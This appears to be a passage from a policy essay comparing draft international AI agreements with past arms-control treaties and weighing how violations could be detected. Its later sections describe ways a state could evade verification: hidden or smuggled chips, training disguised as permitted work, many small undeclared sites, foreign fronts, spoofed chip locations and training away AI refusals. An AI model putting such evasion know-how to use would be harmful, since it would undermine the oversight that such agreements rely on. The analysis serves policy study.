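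Iran now makes a similar argument. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran reaffirmed its commitment to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow. Iran may be hiding something, but the threat of attack would give it reason to refuse even if it were not.

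Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could count without inspectors. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but satellites had made counting easier by the time of the 1972 SALT I agreement.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that better procedures can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Inspectors at AI data centres would need similar tools, because these sites may hold valuable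 model weights, secret methods and military work.

Officials can also exaggerate the danger of inspections. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections were meant more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials said and wrote, and readers cannot always tell a real fear from an excuse. But because objections can be excuses, a new government might accept inspections that its predecessor had refused.

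### Nuclear agreements in 2026

The members of the NPT meet every five years to review it. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the document no longer condemned the attacks on Iranian facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the conference president then sought agreement just on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

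New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also ended in 2026, expiring on 5 February without a replacement. The two governments had extended it by five years in 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia would weaken non-proliferation.

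The NPT remains in force, and a failed review conference does not release anyone from its obligations. The greater danger is that a member leaves. Tserkovny (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* in late November that bills to withdraw from the treaty were before Iran's parliament. If the United States, China and Russia cannot agree on how to review a treaty they have all belonged to for decades, they will probably find it even harder to agree on a new one on AI.

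### Battleships, germs, exports and refrigerants

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It had no inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. The five powers scrapped ships and built almost no new battleships for over a decade, but they competed in types that the treaty restricted less, such as cruisers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Large AI data centres are about as conspicuous as shipyards, but an agreement that limited only large data centres would give developers a similar incentive to move to smaller sites and better algorithms.

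The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no means of verifying compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A large secret programme can therefore last for well over a decade if it resembles ordinary research and nobody has a right to inspect it. A secret AI project would be easier to find if it needed a large data centre, but not if it needed only a few hundred chips.

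From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Some restricted goods still got through. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union also decided in the late 1960s to clone IBM's System/360 computers, but by the time the clones appeared, IBM had announced its next line. Soviet computing stayed well behind, although central planning may have held it back as much as the export controls did.

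After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that companies want to sell to excluded states, so controls tend to weaken when the threat seems smaller. Suppliers of AI chips would face the same pressure if the threat seemed smaller, even if the controls themselves were the reason.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. Its members banned trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined and restricted imports of products containing them. A country that stayed outside could therefore lose suppliers and customers, and it stood to lose more of them as more countries joined. Poorer countries had more time to comply and received money to help them switch. Every UN member state has now joined.

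Members of the Montreal Protocol could detect violations from a distance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Trade rules like the protocol's might work for AI, because countries outside an agreement would need chips from its members. But industry had found good substitutes for CFCs, and a secret training run would leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

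### How AI compares

| | Scarce inputs | Visibility | Copying | Civilian value | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | High for reactors, lower for enrichment plants | Designs can leak, but the material is hard to make | High for energy | Years |
| Biological weapons | Few | Very low | Easy, since organisms multiply | High for medicine and research | Months to years |
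| Battleships | Large shipyards, guns and armour | Very high | Slow and expensive | None | Years |
| Cold War computers and machine tools | Precision parts and know-how | Low after delivery | Possible but slow | High | Years |
| CFCs | Few | Emissions measurable in the air | Easy | High, but with good substitutes | Years |
| Frontier AI | Advanced chips and skilled people | High for large data centres, low for research and copied weights | Almost free for weights and methods, very hard for chips | Very high | Months |

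AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its dependence on an input that few can make. It is closer to biology, where controls have worked less well, in how easily it can be copied and how much civilian value it has. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe nuclear weapons as a technology that transformed warfare but few other sectors, whereas AI may transform many at once. States that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power, but those that gave up frontier AI might lose much of its economic benefit unless others gave them access.

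They also point out that once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, another thousand warheads added little military advantage, so the two countries could agree to reduce their numbers. If each more capable AI model brings a further military advantage, states will remain tempted to break an agreement.

The NPT requires states to give three months' notice before withdrawing, which would be a very long time for AI. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the leading model.

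### Have major powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which the major powers held back from developing a powerful weapon with no substitute. They argue that the apparent exceptions involved weapons that were easy to give up. Governments already had nuclear weapons when they renounced biological ones, and British analysts thought biological weapons would add almost nothing to deterrence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when few experts thought them useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences that did not yet work well, and the United States left it when such defences began to look practical.

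The Washington Naval Treaty comes closest to an exception. In 1922 battleships were the main measure of sea power, and the five strongest navies gave up many they had built or planned. But they kept others, and aircraft carriers and submarines could take over some of the battleships' roles.

Emery-Xu and colleagues go too far in claiming that no treaty sets a precedent for verified limits on the major powers. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and sent inspectors into both countries. Missiles on ships and aircraft could serve much of the same purpose, so the treaty fits their narrower claim about substitutes, but it still shows that rival superpowers can accept intrusive inspections.

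Emery-Xu and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that there is no precedent for governments renouncing a weapon that has no substitute. This claim is hard to disprove too, because almost every weapon has a partial substitute. Whether superintelligence has one depends on what governments expect from it. If they think nuclear weapons and weaker AI would still protect them, they already have a substitute and could renounce superintelligence. If they think superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces, they have no substitute, and renouncing it would have no precedent by Emery-Xu and colleagues' account.

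There have been too few such cases to show that an agreement is impossible. Suppose major powers had five real chances to give up a weapon that had no substitute, and failed every time. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success, all five would fail about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). Even if each had a 45 per cent chance of success, all five would fail one time in twenty.

The cases are not independent either, since the United States and the Soviet Union took part in most of them. Coe and Vaynman's periods cover almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but there are only three, and Coe and Vaynman chose them and also proposed the theory. Cases like these can show that something is possible, as the INF Treaty did for inspections between rivals, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how likely the United States and China would be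 to sign an AI agreement or keep it.

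## Draft agreements and what they offer the followers

Three proposals are detailed enough to compare term by term. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, suppliers would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that regulate frontier AI. Scher and colleagues have drafted a fifteen-article treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China would audit each other's data centres, raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s.

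Researchers wrote all three drafts without having to persuade anyone to sign, so the drafts can show that a set of terms is coherent, but not that any government would accept it.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | Regulates its developers and polices chip exports | Stops training above 10^24 FLOP and gives up its lead | Publishes its methods and lets others catch up |
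| A follower | Accepts an agency's safety rules | Accepts the same limits as the leader | Accepts the same ceiling and audits |
| A non-party | Cannot buy advanced AI chips in quantity | Cannot buy AI chips and may face sabotage or attack | Has no licensed supply of new chips |
| Main inducements | Chips | Chips, and a veto for China | A tie for China; models, data centres and revenue for others |
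| Who decides | The states that supply chips | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, case by case |

### What leader and follower would give up

Belfield would demand the least of the leader, the United States. American companies could keep training more capable models, but they would have to assess the risks beforehand, protect the weights and let outsiders test the trained models. A follower would adopt similar rules and let a new International AI Agency check that it complies.

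Under the scheme, chip makers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner. Auditors would later check these records, and new chips would have security features, such as one that slows or stops a chip unless it keeps receiving a signed approval. Suppliers would cut off states outside the agency only at the last stage. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which would give a follower time to develop its own chips.

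Scher and colleagues would limit both sides to smaller training runs than they have already carried out. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP would rule out another model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much compute. Developers could use up to 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. New training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. These rules would apply in every member state, so a French company could not train a model in that range if the Chinese inspectors objected.

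Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small laboratories could keep working without supervision.

The treaty would also restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them. A technical body would decide whether to ban this research or only monitor it. Members could buy chip-making equipment from one another only with the consent of both the United States and China. These clauses would hurt China more than the United States, because they could keep China's chip factories at their present level for decades, and American companies already get advanced chips from Taiwan.

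Under Plan A, the leader would give up its secrets and some speed. Governments would first declare their chips and pause all new training while they negotiated, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would then train new models in audited data centres from the early 2030s, and the United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same rate.

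In an interview for *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo discusses the plan, which would require companies to publish their model designs and training methods. He expects this openness, together with slower progress, to let other companies and countries catch up. This would be a large concession, because American developers now work hard to keep such methods from Chinese competitors.

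### What members would get

The trade clause may be the most valuable part of Scher and colleagues' treaty for China. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so Chinese companies could buy the American chips that export controls now deny them. They would have to use the chips in monitored data centres for permitted work, such as running existing models for more customers. That fits the Chinese government's aim of spreading AI through the economy. Smaller members would get the same access to chips and would pay nothing towards the coalition's regular budget, which the United States and China would fund.

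Belfield's inducement depends on chips going out of date. He argues that a state cannot buy one large stock and then ignore the rules, because its competitors will have better chips within a few years or even months. He may overrate this, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier without a normal supply of the newest chips. If suppliers did not fully trust a state, they could also offer it chips with slow connections between them, which are hard to combine into a large training cluster.

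Plan A offers China parity with the United States. Other countries would be observers with little or no vote. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the same AI models and a share of the wealth AI produces. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage of their own. He expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and industrial profits. He is probably right, because the plan depends on controlling a supply chain that runs through these countries.

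Some of these benefits could also reach a member much sooner than others. Chips could arrive within months of signing, but a share of the wealth from AI in the late 2030s would depend on promises that later governments might not keep.

### What staying out would cost

Belfield would deny states outside the agreement only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his colleagues estimated make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. Those states could still buy chips for phones and ordinary computers. Members would have a reason to enforce the ban, because they would not want a "compute haven" with lax rules to take business from their own companies. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many AI chips, to resent the conditions.

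Scher and colleagues propose a much heavier penalty for staying out. Except in rare cases, non-members could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need authorisation to buy any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. That includes the processors in most phones and computers, so staying out would put a country's electronics supply at risk. Its companies could still rent monitored AI chips in member states, but members could stop this too.

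A non-member that tried to build superintelligence would first face sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could sabotage its project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The treaty would treat any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a non-member could face these measures for training a model like DeepSeek-V3.

Members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind, but non-members would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. Such a threat would be less believable against India, which has nuclear weapons, than against a small state.

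### Who would decide

Under Belfield's scheme, the supplying states could stop exports to any state that failed the agency's checks. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and Western worries about espionage. China would then have to satisfy rules it had no part in writing to regain access to chips.

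Scher and colleagues give China and the United States equal power. The two countries are the first members of the coalition's Executive Council, which acts only when both agree, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Other members could recommend amendments but not block them. Inspectors would also need the council's consent to visit a suspected site. The United States and China could therefore each prevent an inspection on their own territory, while France and India could not.

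Plan A has no comparable procedure. Each government would regulate its own companies and watch what the others did. The plan would treat a training practice as dangerous if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe, as quoted in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong.

Disputes would be especially dangerous under Plan A because each side could destroy the other's new data centres. Each might hold a switch that disables the other's chips. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other could destroy the buildings without killing anyone. If the deal collapsed, both countries would then return to roughly the compute they had before it.

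According to the critique, no government would give a rival so much power over its economy without knowing how the two would settle disagreements. Radar can show that nuclear missiles are coming, but the only warning of a dangerous AI project might come from experts who disagree. China might also destroy both sides' chips on purpose if its economy depended on them less than the other side's did. Friedman adds that a false alarm could tempt a government to strike first.

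Kokotajlo replied below the critique that his team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks openness and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. That might be true, but a government deciding whether to sign would still not know what it could be forced to accept.

### How the limits would end

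A follower that accepts limits will want to know how long they last. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specifies when its purpose has been achieved. The treaties mainly cover how a member can leave before then. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also has no end date. They suggest lifting the limits once researchers agree on how to control superintelligence and governments have set up a jointly monitored AI project, but leave the details open.

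It is hard to write a condition for ending the limits that nobody can exploit. With a fixed end date, developers could prepare to race once the limits expired. If the limits ended after some years without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause one. Finke considers progress in safety research and in society's preparations the most accurate guide, but governments might disagree about how much progress was enough.

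He therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would reassure a follower that feared permanent second place. It would also let a state that wanted to race get out of the agreement easily, by rejecting every condition.

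Finke would also let members withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up with the leading members and is starting to build a data centre for those chips. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. If members had to wait longer than that to leave, the outside state could begin training before they were free to respond. If no outside state could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

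The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice to withdraw, so in the same scenario the outsider's data centre could be running eight months before a member was free to leave. But they want the coalition to stop the outsider rather than race it. A departing member would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, which might leave it with fewer chips than when it joined, and it could still face attack afterwards. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT, and the United States or China would be much harder to coerce.

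Plan A's pause in the mid-2030s would last until researchers could make more capable AI safe. The plan forecasts that they will succeed by about 2040, but the pause could continue indefinitely if they don't. China would probably accept an open-ended pause more readily if it were tied for first place than if it were second.

### Terms for Beijing and terms for Washington

Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI is not enough to produce an agreement, because both governments also care about who is ahead. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Washington would find these concessions the hardest to accept. If an agreement preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back.

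This conflict does not rule out every agreement. Suppose Washington expects to be 12 months ahead without one, while Beijing expects to be only 2 months behind. If each would give up 3 months of its position for greater safety, Washington needs a lead of at least 9 months and Beijing will accept at most 5, so they cannot agree. If each would give up 6 months, both can accept an American lead of between 6 and 8 months. If they expected the same lead without a deal, any value they placed on safety would leave some room for bargaining. But a tie, as in Plan A, would require Washington to give up all 12 months.

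The plan's answer is that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Astral Codex Ten adds that Beijing shares many American worries about the speed of AI and the disruption it causes. Kokotajlo said in his reply to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. He conceded that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to sign.

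Measurements do not show China clearly falling further behind, so its reply to a proposed agreement depends on how its leaders expect the new American chip rule and the automation of AI research to affect the gap. If they expect to stay close, they may prefer to wait.

The reply also does not explain why Washington would agree. Astral Codex Ten explains that the plan is meant to have other countries behave realistically but assumes that the United States will act wisely, and therefore agree. Even a willing president would need laws and money from Congress and the Senate's approval for a formal treaty, and might have to defend the policy in court, Friedman points out.

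A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain by signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would also have to slow its much larger open programme, so it would gain only if the delay hurt the United States more than it hurt China.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment called a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable and recommended narrow talks on extreme risks instead.

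The AI Futures Project is not optimistic either. Rodriguez and Cox report that it puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman cites its estimate that such an agreement would have a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects the regulation to slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American work. The United States could start without Chinese consent, but it would lose its lead if Chinese companies depend less on American work than he thinks.

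### Which offers suit which followers

China is short of chips now, so access to them is probably a stronger inducement than the prospect of a tie in the 2030s. A veto would also stop the United States and its allies from rewriting the agreement without China's consent. But Friedman argues that Chinese leaders may understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control. Scher and colleagues' restrictions on chip research conflict directly with that preference. Negotiators could let Chinese chip factories keep improving under inspection, but the United States would then have less power to respond if China left the agreement.

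A rising ceiling may also suit China better than a ban. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre that holds unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington, wants China and the United States to cooperate on developing AI as well as governing it, though the centre does not speak for the Chinese government.

Belfield's scheme would make the supply of chips depend on continued approval. States that rely on foreign AI have had reason to avoid that kind of dependence since the American order of June 2026. Plan A's data centres would help these states more because they would be on the states' own territory, although the United States and China would still control the supply of replacement chips. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which these states could otherwise fall back on, but Kokotajlo says it could still work without that ban.

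India could benefit from more chips and better models even if it never trained a frontier model. France would probably want to keep training its own models, so Plan A suits it better than Scher and colleagues' treaty. Plan A's published methods and slower frontier would help Mistral catch up. The United Arab Emirates already has money, so it would care more about chips than about a share of AI revenue.

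Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the United States and China could cap chip production, which would reduce sales for companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The draft allows the Executive Council to admit states with special leverage over AI, and South Korea or the Netherlands might insist on a seat. Taiwan would be harder to include because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept the rules and inspections without becoming a member, as it already does with the NPT.

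## Whether cheating could be detected and answered

All three draft agreements depend on someone noticing a violation in time for the other parties to act. Inspectors would have to check how each state uses its declared chips and look for chips and projects it has kept secret.

| Way to cheat | Main checks | Readiness | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding chips | Sales records, power and satellite data, inspections | Usable now, given access | Smuggled chips, many small sites |
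| Misusing declared chips | Inspectors on site, job records, limits on connections, monitoring hardware | Inspectors now, hardware in about two years at best | Training disguised as permitted work |
| Training at small sites | Chip tracking, low limits for declaring chips | Partly usable now | Each site looks ordinary |
| Working abroad | Export licences, location tracking, customer records | Partly in use | Middlemen, states outside the agreement |
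| Improving methods on a few chips | Interviews, document checks, whistleblowers | Usable now | Small, loyal teams |

### Hidden chips

Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from factory and sales records. If a country has bought a million chips, and inspectors count 960,000 in its data centres and see proof that 25,000 broke, the government has to account for the other 15,000.

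*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because a state can spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

Sales records do not show who ended up with smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China through 2025, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips there. American authorities have secretly put trackers in some suspicious shipments, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (OODA Loop). Trackers can expose a smuggling route, but they do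 not locate chips that arrived earlier.

New chips could also report their own location. A chip would sign a message with a secret key and send it to servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of contacting it, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. However, anyone who extracts the key can send the reply from another computer, so the chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

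High power use makes large sites hard to hide. With chips like the H100, a hidden project of 500,000 chips would need about 500 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites could spot a single site that size during construction, but fifty sites of 10 megawatts each could pass for factories or commercial data centres. Power and satellite data are therefore more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for proving that a country has no hidden chips. Scher and colleagues would combine these data with mandatory reporting, espionage, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites.

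### Forbidden work on declared chips

A state could also train a forbidden model in a data centre that inspectors already know about. A centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If each chip does about 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.32 per cent of the total. Inspectors who relied only on counting chip-hours would have to account for nearly all of them to rule out such a run.

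Random checks need less work. The operator records every job, and inspectors rerun parts of a random sample to see whether the results match the records. If 0.32 per cent of the recorded jobs are false and all jobs are equal in size, rerunning 100 of them has a 27 per cent chance of exposing a false one, and rerunning 1,000 has a 96 per cent chance. The reruns have to take place in a data centre that both governments trust to keep their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

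They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text to customers but not the much larger amounts of data that groups of chips exchange when training a model together. If a model has a trillion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, the chips have to send two terabytes at every step, which takes more than two days at 10 megabytes a second. Better compression would weaken this check, and by the arithmetic above, 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about three months. The method therefore suits an agreement with a higher threshold better than it suits the treaty Scher and colleagues have drafted.

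Another approach adds a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the chip connects to. A sealed case destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They doubt that inspectors could rely on simpler signs such as power consumption, because a government with enough engineers could probably disguise them.

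### Small sites and foreign sites

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without declaring them. A hundred rooms with 16 each would hold 1,600 chips, which cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If the chips were linked without losses, they could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, fifty times the treaty's limit on training. Even if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their capacity, they would reach five times the limit.

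If one buyer split its chips among several rooms, no single room would break the rule on chip numbers. Inspectors would have to notice that the same buyer controlled all the rooms, or detect the network traffic between them. A lower limit would help, but it would also bring many universities and small companies under inspection.

A state that trains abroad through a company it secretly controls can keep the training out of its own records. Chip location tracking would show that the chips were in Malaysia, for example, but not who was using them. To identify the users, inspectors need the data centre's customer records, though some of the customers listed may be middlemen. If the host country is outside the agreement, inspectors have no right to enter, and the members have to rely on spies, informants or their control over the supply of new chips.

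### Better methods on a few chips

Research into better methods leaves few physical traces, because researchers can test many ideas on a handful of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists interviews, checks of documents and training records, and reviews of code as ways to inspect AI developers. Inspectors could also ask where well-known researchers have gone and why they have stopped publishing.

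Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each of 200 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, independently of the others, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one does. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance with 200 people is also 18 per cent. The long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme, despite its size, suggests that each person's chance of reporting can be very small.

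AI could make cheating harder to detect by taking over research, since fewer people would then need to know about a project. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. A government running a secret project could also train the refusals away.

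### How better algorithms wear down a threshold

Better methods do the most damage to an agreement by reducing the compute a violation needs. Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a six-month training run would need this many H100s:

| Years from now | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
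| 0 | 6,300 | 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 700 | 180 |
| 4 | 400 | 78 | 5 |
| 6 | 99 | 9 | Less than 1 |

The outer columns use the *International AI Safety Report*'s range for past gains. If efficiency triples every year, the capability fits under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years. After 5.4 years it fits on 16 chips, which nobody has to declare. It fits on 16 chips after 3.3 years at the fast end of the range and 8.6 years at the slow end.

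The parties could keep lowering the limits, but to offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut the number of undeclared chips allowed from 16 to less than one within three years. Inspectors would then be responsible for every AI chip in private hands. According to Astral Codex Ten, no agreement would be workable once somebody can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns.

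Restrictions on research could postpone that point. If they cut the pace of improvement to a tenth, the capability would take 42 years instead of 4.2 to fit under the training limit. Small projects may also benefit less than these figures imply, because some methods work only with a lot of compute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A made an informal guess that such methods account for about 90 per cent of past progress. If that is right, an agreement could last several times longer.

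### The estimate for a Chinese secret project

The AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could hide under Plan A. It assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. The forecasters put an 80 per cent chance on China being able to acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent is just above the forecast range and three times the median of 0.5 per cent.

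Astral Codex Ten adds that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Readers found this hard to believe, because the pause in Plan A begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The plan's defenders answer that the secret project would have very little compute. They assume the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029 and uses half of them for AI research.

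A rough calculation shows how much depends on the link between compute and research speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times the compute makes progress about five times as fast, while Gan's square-root rule makes it only about three times as fast. A secret project would need this long to do what the open projects could do in one year:

| Hidden chips | Share of the world's compute | Years needed, AI Futures Project's rule | Years needed, Gan's rule |
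|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 41 | 14 |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 25 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 12 | 6 |

With 3 million chips, the project's own rule gives just over a decade, and Gan's gives about half that. Both estimates leave out help from published methods, which would shorten the time. However, Plan A favors progress that comes mainly from more chips, which a secret project cannot copy.

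The chance of success also depends on how long the project has to stay hidden. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering it each year, it has a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden for twelve years and a 53 per cent chance for six. If their chance is 20 per cent a year, these figures fall to 7 and 26 per cent. A project that stayed hidden would still have to succeed at its research. Plan A's defenders expect that by 2040 reliable lie detectors, which nobody has yet, and better monitoring of data centres will improve detection so much that governments could be very confident no secret project existed.

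Smuggling is a reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent figure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that about 3 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have already been smuggled to China. Inspectors could still find many of those chips, which would make up only 0.3 per cent of the supply in 2029. So the 98.5 per cent figure depends less on past smuggling than on whether the United States can stop most smuggling before an agreement begins.

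An unexpected discovery could matter more. By a common estimate, the human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. If somebody found a method as efficient as the brain, a project with 500,000 such chips could in principle run 500,000 human-level researchers. Nobody knows how to do this, and we can't predict from any trend when somebody will.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement considers such a discovery likely. He therefore wants only researchers with security clearances to learn about advances, and he wants American and Chinese officials to work in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method, and each could use it in secret. Restricting access would keep the method from other states and private groups but would not stop the two governments from cheating.

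### Checking without learning secrets

The conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe also applies to AI sites. An inspector could copy the weights, training code or customers' data, and even the layout of the building and its power supply could help a government plan an attack.

Engineers are working on checks that reveal one fact and nothing else. For example, the two governments could agree on a program that tests a model for a dangerous skill and releases only the score. They would run it in a sealed part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. The owner would not see the test questions in advance, and the inspectors would not see the model's weights.

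Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from the file of weights, and changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. If the two models' fingerprints match, they are the same model. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights.

Nvidia already sells chips with a version of the sealed environment, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not withstand an attack by a major state. They add that tests for dangerous skills are still immature, so even a secure test could give a wrong result. In the longer term, both sides might let an AI system they trust examine everything in a data centre and report only whether it found a violation. Each government would first have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the system.

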